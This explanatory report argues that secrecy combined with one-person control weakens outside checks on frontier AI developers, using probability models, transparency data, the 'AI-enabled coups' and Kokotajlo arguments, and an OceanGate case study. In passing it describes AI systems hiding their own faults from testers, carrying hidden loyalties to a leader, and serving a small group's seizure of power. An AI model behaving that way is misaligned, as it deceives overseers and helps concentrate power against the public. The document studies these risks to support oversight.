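# Secrecy and one-owner control as a risk factor in frontier AI development

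## What closed, owner-controlled AI development means

In closed, owner-controlled AI development, a company builds very capable AI systems while showing outsiders little of its work and ultimately answering to one person. Many secretive companies have no dominant owner, and some founders with full control publish a good deal. The combination matters because developers can miss a danger in their system, or prefer not to look for one, and the usual remedy is for someone else to notice it and object. Secrecy makes it less likely that anyone will notice, and an owner whom nobody can overrule makes it less likely that an objection will change anything.

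Companies build frontier AI, unlike the owner working alone on a remote estate in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), because the work takes more chips, money and people than one person could hide. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI since February 2026, has a contract to supply computing to another developer, Anthropic, for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Work on that scale involves suppliers, investors and hundreds of staff, who all learn something about it, but the number who learn the important things may still be small. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether a secret human-level system is trustworthy.

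### The basic terms

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, sets a measurable threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including later fine-tuning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, instead includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. These definitions can classify the same model differently. A developer with a more efficient training method could match the leaders and stay under California's threshold, while an older, less efficient model stays above it long after others have overtaken it. Capability is the better guide to danger, but a developer knows the operation count before anyone has tested the model.

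At an owner-dominated developer, one person can set policy, and appoint or remove those who might object, without anyone else's consent. That person doesn't need to own most of the company. Super-voting shares typically carry 10 votes each, and sometimes 20, according to Fortune (2026), so a founder with a minority of the shares can win every shareholder vote. This arrangement is common at American technology firms, whose founders usually defend it as a way to protect long-term plans.

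An outside check is a person or body that can learn what a developer is doing and whose job or position does not depend on the owner. A safety team that the owner can dismiss does not qualify, even if it sees everything, and neither does a newspaper that nobody at the developer will talk to.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including use before or without public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, limit the term to systems available only to the organisation that developed them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that limit because it excludes a model that is on public sale but also does sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data for its successor. Their broader definition suits an assessor better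 because the internal copy may differ from the one on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which staff use for research. They note that an internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy gets, such as starting training runs or changing experimental code.

Third-party access is outside evaluators' access to a model, its records or the staff who built it. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing before release. In this section, release means making a model available to someone outside the company, which is close to how SB 53 uses "deploy". A test in the fifth month of internal use therefore still counts as pre-deployment.

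### Who can catch a mistake

Six groups can normally catch a developer's mistake. Each needs certain knowledge and a certain power, and either is of little use alone.

| Who | What they must know | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | That the model exists, what it can do and how it did in tests | Delay the work or go over a manager's head, and keep their jobs |
| Directors | What management knows, including about unreleased models | Refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive |
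| Investors | Which risks the company is running and who decides on them | Vote out directors, sell, or refuse more money |
| Outside evaluators | Which version they are testing, with which safeguards, and what the company's own tests found | Test it properly and publish the result |
| Regulators | Which developers and models exist, including models in internal use | Demand records, inspect, and impose a penalty or a halt |
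| Journalists | That there is something to ask about, usually from a worker, a user or a document | Confirm the story and publish it without the company's consent |

Employees are closest to the work and see problems first, but the owner can usually dismiss them, so they are not an outside check. Even a formal safety body may only have the power to advise. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The graders could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Neither company is dominated by an owner in the way xAI is, so weak internal checks are also a problem at companies without a dominant owner.

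Directors can legally dismiss a chief executive, but a director whom the owner can remove is no more independent than an employee. Investors can exert pressure by voting or by leaving, but a founder can take away both options. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that when the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its first outside money in 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used a partnership that locks investors in for five years and gives them no votes. If those investors learn of a danger, they may be able to do nothing about it except complain.

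Outside evaluators can find what insiders have overlooked. Charnock and colleagues cite a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is a single case, and Anthropic invited the test. Evaluators also depend on the developer when it pays them or decides whether to invite them back, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

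Regulators and journalists rely heavily on the information that emerges once a product is on sale, when users complain, researchers probe it, reporters write about it and competitors take it apart. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only inside a company produces none of this, so information leaves the company only when the company chooses to release it. They add that an official with the power to demand records must know which company and system to ask about, and may be unable to learn that without the records. A whistleblower, meaning a worker who reports danger or wrongdoing to a manager, an authority or the public, is one of the few other ways for officials to find out.

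### Three kinds of secrecy

People use the word "secrecy" for three practices, and two of them are often reasonable.

Security secrecy protects a model's weights, and the methods behind them, from theft. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model. Hardly anyone argues for weakening this protection. AI Futures Project wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists to study them and criticise the company's safety case (its written argument that the system is safe), but it still wants to keep the weights from terrorists.

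Companies keep research secret from rivals for commercial reasons, and Stix and colleagues expect this secrecy to increase. If the first company to build human-level AI stands to take the whole market, a leading developer has reason to stop selling its best model and use it for its own research instead. Ordinary commercial secrecy is milder and covers details such as the share of computing a company gives to internal models, which would reveal its strategy to competitors, or the details of a new model family, which could reveal a training run well before launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can address most concerns about disclosing such details in simple ways, by publishing a rough summary or delaying publication, while telling auditors and regulators straight away.

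Secrecy is dangerous when it keeps overseers, whose job is to object, from learning that a model exists, that it failed a test, or that staff have switched off a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details about frontier systems should stay confidential, but they see no need to keep them from auditors. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI company's auditor could likewise read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a non-disclosure agreement, and publish only the conclusions.

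The same fact can fall under all three headings, depending on who is asking for it. For example, publishing a flaw in the filter that blocks dangerous requests would help attackers, and telling a rival about it might reveal how the filter works, but hiding it from a government tester leaves the flaw in place. Anthropic and OpenAI gave non-public versions of such filters to the UK's AI Security Institute and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models for the US government by agreement with developers. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the filters.

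An assessor can therefore ask who a developer is keeping a fact from, and whether a vetted outsider could see it under confidentiality terms. A refusal on security grounds can be legitimate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that an evaluator who can retrain a model and inspect its filters learns things that would help an attacker if they leaked. They also list ordinary precautions, such as expiring accounts, logs of who opened which file, and on-site reading rooms. Security is a weaker reason to refuse access when those precautions are in place. Similarly, SB 53 allows a developer to black out trade secrets and security details in its published documents but prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

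### Two scales

Two separate scales help to place a developer: visibility, or how much outsiders can see, and one-person control, or how far one individual decides.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a partial measure of visibility. It scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Some developers disclose even less than the low scorers. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, plans to release nothing until it has built a safe superhuman system. When it reached a valuation of $32 billion, CTech found no product, no public roadmap and a one-page website. The company's employees did not name it on LinkedIn.

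These scores measure what companies tell the public, mostly about models already on sale. A developer could score well while secretly running an unreleased model, and one that publishes little could still give government testers access. The scorers cannot confirm everything they read. The Future of Life Institute, which also grades information sharing, says it has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

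No comparable index covers one-person control. Three of the four indicators in the institute's governance grade concern whistleblowing, so an F is poor evidence of a dominant owner. An assessor has to check directly who holds the votes and offices. xAI is near the top of the scale because Musk holds 85.1% of the votes in its parent company. Anthropic is much lower because a trust whose members have no financial stake can gain the power to choose most of its board.

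Secrecy and one-owner control can vary independently. At Meta, for example, transparency changed while control did not. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and he controlled the company throughout the period that Wan and colleagues cover. Of the six developers in all three editions of their index, Meta was the most transparent in 2023 and the least in 2025. It lost 29 points, about half its score, in the last year alone. Other companies' scores fell too, so Zuckerberg's control does not explain the drop, but it does mean that no shareholder vote could have reversed it against his wishes.

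OpenAI is an example of the opposite combination. A nonprofit board controlled the company when it finished GPT-4, but the company still used the model internally for six months before releasing it. IBM has high visibility and no controlling shareholder, though its models are not at the frontier. xAI has low visibility and high owner control, the combination that should worry an assessor most.

DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder is firmly in charge, but it publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and examine them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, still describes both DeepSeek and Meta as quite opaque despite their open releases. Outsiders can use the weights to test what a model does, but can learn little from them about what data went into it, what the company's own tests found, or what else the company is running.

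### The example lab

The worked examples use a fictional developer, the example lab, with these figures:

- The founder holds 30% of the shares, each with ten votes. Others hold the remaining 70%, with one vote each.
- The lab has 400 staff, and 20 of them know of its strongest model.
- It has 30,000 AI chips.
- It uses the strongest model internally for five months before release.

For every 100 shares, the founder casts 300 votes and everyone else together casts 70, so the founder holds about 81% of the vote. The chips are enough for frontier work. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they pass California's threshold of 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

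This scenario is plausible. Five months is slightly less time than GPT-4 spent inside OpenAI before its release, and it falls within the three to nine months that AI Futures Project guesses is typical between a new capability and its announcement. Only 20 of the 400 staff know about the model, and the rest cannot object to something they have not heard of. Even if the founder is careful and honest, for those five months an evaluator, regulator or journalist will learn of the model only if the founder or one of those 20 people decides to mention it, apart from anything the law obliges the lab to report.

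## How secrecy and one person's control weaken checks

Leaders can misjudge an AI model without being careless or dishonest, because tests are always incomplete and the people who run them usually want the project to succeed. Secrecy and one-person control make such mistakes harder to correct. Fewer people look for errors, and those who do depend on the owner. People who object tend to leave or lose their jobs, and outsiders cannot check the company's claims. AI systems also increasingly do work that once required staff, who could have refused to do it or reported it.

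### Fewer people looking for errors

Suppose, as a simple model, that a project's true value is -1, where a negative value means it does more harm than good. Nobody can observe that value, so each judge estimates it with a random, normally distributed error with a standard error of 1, and approves the project if the estimate is above zero. A lone judge approves it only by overrating it by more than one standard error, which happens 16% of the time. If the company instead averages the estimates of five judges who err independently, their errors partly cancel. The standard error of the average is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and the company approves the project only 1.3% of the time.

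The mistakes cancel only if the judges make different ones. People who read the same internal test results, sit in the same meetings and own shares in the same company are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average is √((1 + 4 × 0.8)/5), or about 0.92. The five judges then approve the harmful project about 14% of the time, which is hardly better than one judge alone. Even a thousand such judges would approve it 13% of the time. Averaging the founder's estimate with that of a single outsider, whose errors were unrelated to the founder's, would lower the chance to 8%.

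The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative, not measured, but dependence on one owner plausibly raises it. Staff who owe their jobs to the founder have a reason to find out what the founder thinks before giving their own view. The averages also assume that the founder follows them. If the founder can ignore everyone else, the chance returns to 16%, regardless of how many advisers there are or how independent they are.

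The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), suggests that developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback about abilities. If a model can't write working code, its makers soon find out, but a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances may pass every test they thought of. Bostrom infers that outside views would help safety work more than they would help other research. He presents this as a plausible guess and gives no data for it.

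### What vetoes cost

Independent judges are useful, but giving each of them a veto can block beneficial projects as well as harmful ones. The table compares a harmful project, with a true value of -1, to a beneficial one, with a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 84% |
| The average of five independent judges | 1.3% | 98.7% |
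| The average of five judges with correlated errors (0.8) | 14% | 86% |
| A majority of five independent judges | 3% | 97% |
| Five independent judges who must all agree | 0.01% | 42% |
| Any one of five independent judges, acting alone | 58% | 99.99% |

Unanimity stops nearly every harmful project, but it approves a beneficial one only 42% of the time, because each of the five voters has a 16% chance of wrongly turning it down. A majority vote blocks far fewer beneficial projects. If harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, and the approval rates in the table hold, unanimity is still the better rule once a harmful project does about 18 times as much harm as a beneficial one does good. A system that might escape its makers' control could reach that threshold, but an ordinary product launch is unlikely to.

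The last row of the table is an example of what *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, so harmful projects go ahead too often. With the same true value and errors as above, the chance that a harmful project goes ahead is about half with four people and 58% with five. The paper treats vetoes as the same problem in reverse. If any one person can block a project, the most pessimistic person decides, and with five people a beneficial project is blocked 58% of the time.

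At an owner-dominated developer, by contrast, only one person can go ahead, so adding staff doesn't make a reckless launch more likely. The closest case in the paper is a deliberately silly rule under which the tallest member of the group decides. This removes the group's bias towards action, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own mistakes. People who start AI companies tend to be hopeful about AI, so a founder is probably a worse choice than the tallest person, and 16% may be too low.

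The curse does apply between companies. If five founders could each build the same dangerous system, and each judged the danger independently, the chance that at least one would go ahead is again 58%. The paper's first remedy is for everyone to share data and reasoning, which secretive companies can't do. Its second is for each of them to be more cautious, because anyone who wants to go ahead while the others hold back has probably overrated the project. In one version of the model, where good and bad projects are equally likely beforehand, a person should act only if their estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54 when two people could act, or 1 when four could. A founder can follow that advice in private, but nobody else can tell whether they have.

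### Objectors leave, and few people remain to report

On average, about four of five independent judges will object to the harmful project. If those four resign or the owner dismisses them, the remaining staff will all be in favour, although the project has not changed. OceanGate, an owner-run company, dismissed a senior employee who had raised safety concerns about its submersible, which imploded in 2023. An assessor who hears that a safety team is unanimous should therefore ask who was on the team a year ago and why any of them left.

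Departures also reduce the number of people who could warn someone outside. At the example lab, 20 people know about the strongest model. Suppose the model is dangerous and each of them has a 5% chance of reporting it during the five months of internal use, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 36%, so the chance of at least one report is 64%. The founder can lower it in two ways:

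- If only 5 people know, each still with a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 23%.
- If 20 people know but fear or loyalty cuts each person's chance to 1%, it is 18%.

With both changes, it is about 5%. Both changes can happen without the founder hiding anything. A company might restrict information to prevent theft, and strict confidentiality agreements are common, but both have the same effect on the number of warnings whatever the motive.

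Even these figures are probably too high for an owner-dominated developer, because its employees don't decide independently. They see what happens to one another, and the same person controls all their jobs. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the founder has publicly dismissed an objector before the danger appears, in which case nobody reports it. Otherwise, each of the 20 has a 10% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 64% to 44%. If all 20 followed the same cue, it would be 5%, the same as for one person. One resignation may also encourage others to speak, but a founder who can dismiss people has more influence over which happens.

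A whistleblower also acts alone, and so might be subject to the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so a rule of deferring to one's peers would have stopped him. One answer Bostrom and colleagues suggest is to count the views of outsiders as well. They also concede that the historical record of people acting alone may be good on balance. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes that concession.

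The harm a mistaken report about an AI company can do depends on who receives it. A mistaken report to a regulator who keeps it confidential leads to an investigation, whereas a mistaken launch may be impossible to undo. It is therefore reasonable to want many people to be able to raise an alarm on their own, but few to be able to start something dangerous on their own. Publishing a model's weights in protest would count as starting something dangerous, since it may also be impossible to undo.

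### Outsiders cannot compare claims with facts

When a company announces "we tested the model and found no serious danger," outsiders who see only the announcement can't tell whether the company tested the model thoroughly, tested it badly, or tested a different version. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a proper test finds 80% of such flaws without raising false alarms. A clean result from that test lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 2%. But if the company would have announced a clean result whatever it found, the chance is still 10%. Because the announcement can be identical in both cases, its value depends on whether anyone outside the company can examine the test.

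Secrecy also weakens warnings. When someone says that a company has built something alarming, the company can dismiss the claim as a grudge, and the public may dismiss it as marketing. Readers debating the AI Futures Project essay argued that people in the industry and their investors may broadly know about secret AI development, but everyone else can call it hype until a credible source confirms it. A document that reaches one person with the authority to act on it is therefore a stronger check than a widespread rumour.

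### AI in place of staff

Until recently, an owner needed many people to build an advanced model, and each of them could refuse to do the work, delay it or tell outsiders about it. That need is shrinking. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) covers figures that Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing documents, first published in October 2026. Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, and each engineer added over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude also "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

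These figures don't mean that Anthropic could manage with a tenth of its engineers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude*. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported 8 times as much code per engineer as in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. A rise from 8 to 45 within months may partly reflect a change in what Anthropic counts. An earlier analysis, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, warns that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a productivity gain, and that the share depends on whether one includes throwaway scripts.

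Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This is somewhat reassuring about mistakes, since a person is still involved, but less so about abuse, because carrying out a plan is the stage at which a subordinate would refuse. An engineer told by the founder to switch off a safeguard can ask why, say no, or later describe the request to an investigator. Claude might refuse too, but that depends on its training, which the company controls. The engineers who remain also have much more code to review, so a harmful change is more likely to get past them.

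*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case, the seizure of power. People trying to seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers, officials and technicians, and many attempts have failed because those people refused. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then use, or reserve the strongest abilities in planning, persuasion and hacking for a small group. Stix and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends.

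Both works describe systems more capable and reliable than those companies sell today, so their arguments concern where the trend leads. Neither argument requires the owner to plan anything from the start. The owner also faces a danger. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant pointed out that someone who relies on AI to take power has to trust it and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. An owner who no longer needs staff has also lost the people who might have noticed the AI pursuing a different goal.

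Suppose the founder of the example lab gives AI enough of the work that 5 people can run the strongest model instead of 20. The chance of a report falls from 64% to 23%, even if nobody is afraid or has signed anything new.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo brought several of these mechanisms together in 2025, in the AI Futures Project essay. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train one before the end of the decade. From there the argument runs as follows:

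1. Companies will be able to keep such a system secret for months, and their leaders will want to, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop.
2. The few dozen people who judge whether the system is trustworthy will answer to an even smaller group of executives and officials, who will decide which concerns to act on.
3. Some faults cause an AI system to hide the fault. Hurried and largely automated development will probably produce at least a few of these, and a small group is likely to miss them.
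4. If the system instead works as its makers intend, the same small group will have unprecedented power and will be tempted to use it.
5. Secrecy achieves little in return, because rivals are already racing nearly as hard as they can and the Chinese government will find out anyway.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that the first premise would fail if an AGI had to learn from millions of conversations with customers during training, because nobody could do that in secret. One reader of the essay objected that progress is too predictable for secrecy to matter much, since anyone can guess that the leading company has a model that remembers more, works for longer, and makes fewer things up. Such a guess might be enough for a competitor or an investor, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether a particular model deceives its testers.

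As part of the second premise, Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House about the project, even if their intentions are bad. A president who first learned of it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The president would also lack the expertise to judge the safety evidence, and would hesitate to consult many experts because any of them might leak. This is speculation, but relying on a single official for oversight has a real weakness, because that official can come to share the owner's interest in secrecy.

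The argument depends most on its third premise, which has the least direct support. Kokotajlo compares AI with rocketry. SpaceX still loses rockets even though its engineers can simulate launches using well-understood physics, and no comparable laws predict what goals a model will acquire in training. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't establish that they will include a system that successfully hides its faults. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the argument as a whole.

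Some readers accepted the fourth premise but denied that openness would help. They argued that whoever sets the system's goals before the system becomes powerful will hold the power, that telling the government would only move that power to the president, and that there is no reliable way to ask humanity as a whole what it wants. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same tiny group would still make the decisions, although many more people would take part in the debate. These readers are right that letting people see a decision doesn't give them the power to stop it, but that is a reason to give them that power as well and hardly justifies secrecy.

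The fifth premise drew the most practical objections. American companies probably don't spy on each other as successfully as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. If a leading company published its internal results, its competitors would learn which lines of research work and could use the news to raise money. With access to the model, they could also train their own systems on its answers. One reply was that the important question is whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety, but nobody in the discussion had evidence either way.

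Among other measures, Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. He estimates that his measures together would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into studying the models and the safety arguments for them. One reader worried about misuse. The reader partly accepted the reply that companies could monitor these researchers closely, and suggested that human reviewers, assisted by AI, check about one conversation in a thousand.

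### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can prevent serious harm. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and use it for anything it can do, and the developer can't get it back. Publishing the weights is just as irreversible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on models whose weights anyone can download, reports that developers and countries differ widely in their safety practices and share no standard for deciding when to release such a model. It proposes that openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment and on demonstrated safety. By that standard, a developer that can't yet show its strongest model is safe should keep the weights secret.

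Bostrom argues that sharing AI research openly can make a race between developers more dangerous. Suppose that making an advanced system safe takes six extra months after everything else is finished, or makes the system a hundred times slower. A developer with a long lead can accept either. If everyone has the same algorithms, the race is close, and a developer that stops to do the safety work may lose the lead to someone less careful. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without safeguards. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but here secrecy is a remedy because it limits how many companies could make the mistake.

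Bostrom also notes the benefits of openness, including a lower chance that a small group will monopolise advanced AI. He quotes Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, giving this as a reason for founding it. Even so, Bostrom concludes that a closer race would probably increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

Bostrom's argument gives a careful developer a good reason to protect its lead. A lead makes a pause possible, but at a developer dominated by its owner, the owner alone decides whether to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that outsiders might dilute the efforts of an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group. Many founders would describe themselves that way, and when a founder is secretive, everyone else has to take that description on trust.

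### Rivals and overseers

Reasons for keeping secrets from rivals don't automatically justify keeping them from overseers. Bostrom's analysis largely supports this distinction, because he considers different kinds of information separately. Sharing source code and new algorithms tightens the race, in his view, but he sees almost no drawback in openness about safety techniques and generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and who controls it. He also favours letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a company's plans, as long as this doesn't reveal too much other information.

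The distinction is harder to maintain when overseers and rivals want the same information. An overseer needs to know what the strongest model can do, but a rival who found out would learn that the goal is reachable and perhaps roughly how to reach it. Any overseer could leak this information. The chance of a leak can be calculated in the same way as the chance of a warning at the example lab. If each of 10 inspectors has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 10,000 researchers, a leak is practically certain even if each has only a 0.1% chance. A company can therefore reasonably show a handful of inspectors things that it would not show to thousands of researchers, and Kokotajlo's wider group should get only access that would do limited harm if abused.

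Owners may also want secrecy because they fear that someone will shut the project down, a motive Kokotajlo lists. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities would help a government see when to take control of a project. An owner with this fear is hiding the model from the overseers themselves, so a promise to keep information from rivals won't be enough. Such an owner may still cite theft and competition, because those reasons sound better. If the owner refuses even a vetted inspector who works on the company's premises and never handles the weights, theft and competition are probably not the main reasons.

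## Owner-run companies that avoided outside checks

OceanGate took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, and Theranos sold blood tests. Each was run by a founder who kept outsiders from properly examining a product that could kill or injure people. Neither company built AI, but officials with the power to demand documents and testimony later reconstructed what happened inside them, and such records are rare for AI developers.

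### OceanGate: who decided

Stockton Rush co-founded OceanGate in 2009 and became chief executive in 2013, when the other founder left. He was also the board's secretary, the chief pilot, a major investor and, according to several employees, effectively the safety officer. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) concludes that these overlapping roles gave him full control of the company's engineering and operations.

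OceanGate had a board that met regularly and had six members by 2023, but Rush controlled what it was told. In 2013 the company recruited a retired Coast Guard rear admiral to the board and advertised his regulatory expertise. He told investigators that he had none, that he had repeatedly told Rush so, and that he couldn't recall a director ever disagreeing with a plan at a meeting he attended. He still regarded Rush as a hero. A director who admires the founder and hears only the founder's account is unlikely to block a plan, even if the bylaws allow it.

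### The check that Rush avoided

Classification societies, which are non-governmental bodies that set engineering standards, usually carry out the independent inspection of ships and submersibles. Their staff review the design before and during construction, watch the critical tests, and return for periodic surveys, a process owners call "classing" a vessel. OceanGate knew the process well, since its first submersible, Antipodes, was classed for as long as the company owned it.

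The company meant to class its deep-diving submersible, Titan, as well, but gave up in 2018. Rush thought the process would take too long and told an industry colleague that it was "too expensive" and "not doable", according to *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. He also claimed that classification societies held back innovation. In 2019 the company added on its blog that classing could not ensure safety, because an annual survey doesn't check whether a crew follows its procedures on each dive.

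The blog was right about the limits of an annual survey, but those limits are a reason to add checks on operations. A classification society would have examined Titan's hull. The innovation argument is weaker still, because societies have a procedure for new technology. An engineer from one society testified that every hull he had seen below 1,000 metres was a sphere, which spreads the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder glued to titanium rings, and it was meant to reach 4,000 metres.

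Government rules were the other obstacle. The US Coast Guard certifies passenger submersibles only to 150 feet, roughly the depth that rescue divers can reach, and the Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres. Industry leaders told investigators that this limit might push operators to break the rules. OceanGate at first had its older submersibles designated as research vessels, a category with little oversight. It called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and by 2022 it charged $250,000 for a place on a dive. It did not register Titan in any country and dived in international waters. When the Bahamas explained that registration there would require classing, OceanGate did not reply, although its lawyer later told a US court that Titan was registered there.

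Canada, where the expeditions set out, did not close the gap in oversight either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Findings from TSB investigation M23A0169* (2026) warns that submersibles are likely to operate without oversight when it depends largely on owners volunteering for it.

### Six warnings

| Date | Who warned | The concern | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An employee in the Coast Guard Reserve | Carrying paying customers without certification was illegal | By the employee's account, Rush said he would buy a congressman if necessary; the employee resigned |
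| January 2018 | David Lochridge, director of marine operations | 26 items on the first hull needed attention before any trials | Rush dismissed him within a week |
| March 2018 | More than 20 submersible professionals | The company's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe | Rush phoned to complain, and the website began to call Titan experimental |
| April 2019 | The owner of another submersible, after a dive in Titan | Loud cracking suggested a flaw in one part of the hull | Rush planned up to five more dives |
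| Spring 2019 | Tony Nissen, director of engineering | The first hull was not fit to visit the Titanic | The company cancelled that year's expedition, and Rush dismissed Nissen |
| July 2022 | A contractor | Passengers had heard a loud bang, and the navigation system kept failing | The company sent her home before her contract ended |

Lochridge's warning came closest to reaching a regulator. He had found visible gaps between the carbon fibre layers in pieces cut from the ends of the hull, and he wanted more testing before anyone dived in it. The day after he submitted his report, Rush and other managers argued with him for two hours. Rush acknowledged that OceanGate had hired Lochridge for his careful approach to safety, but said he now wanted to take the opposite approach. He dismissed Lochridge four days later.

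In February 2018 Lochridge filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. In June OceanGate sued him, partly for giving OSHA confidential information. OSHA's investigator considered the lawsuit "a big red flag" but had a backlog and never began the investigation. The investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never arrived. Lochridge, who had not contacted the Coast Guard himself, withdrew the complaint in December, worn down by the legal fight.

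The Coast Guard investigators call this a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or abandon its plans. That is plausible but uncertain. Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which never went to the Titanic, and OceanGate built its replacement almost three years later by a different method. His demand for thorough testing applied equally to the new hull, but he no longer worked at OceanGate by then.

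The experts who signed the letter had met through the Marine Technology Society, a professional body whose rules prevented it from sending the letter officially. Rush received a draft anyway, but he was free to ignore it, and no regulator was required to act on it.

One internal check worked for a while. Nissen refused to approve the 2019 expedition, which led to further test dives, and a pilot then found a long crack in the hull. Nissen recalled telling Rush that the hull was "done", and OceanGate later scrapped it after laboratory tests. Customers heard only that the support ship had legal difficulties. Nissen also testified that Rush told him two directors wanted someone to take responsibility for the failed hull, and that it would not be Rush. Nissen lost his job over it.

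### How the second hull failed

OceanGate tested two scale models of the new hull design. One imploded at the equivalent of 2,800 metres, and the company stopped the other test at 2,500 metres because the model was about to fail. It changed the manufacturing method and went straight to a full-size hull, which survived a pressure chamber test at the equivalent of 4,200 metres, according to the NTSB. The Coast Guard investigators criticise the 11 test dives that followed, none deeper than 170 metres, though the chamber test weakens that criticism somewhat. However, surviving a few cycles of pressure doesn't show how many more a hull can take, and OceanGate never properly worked that out.

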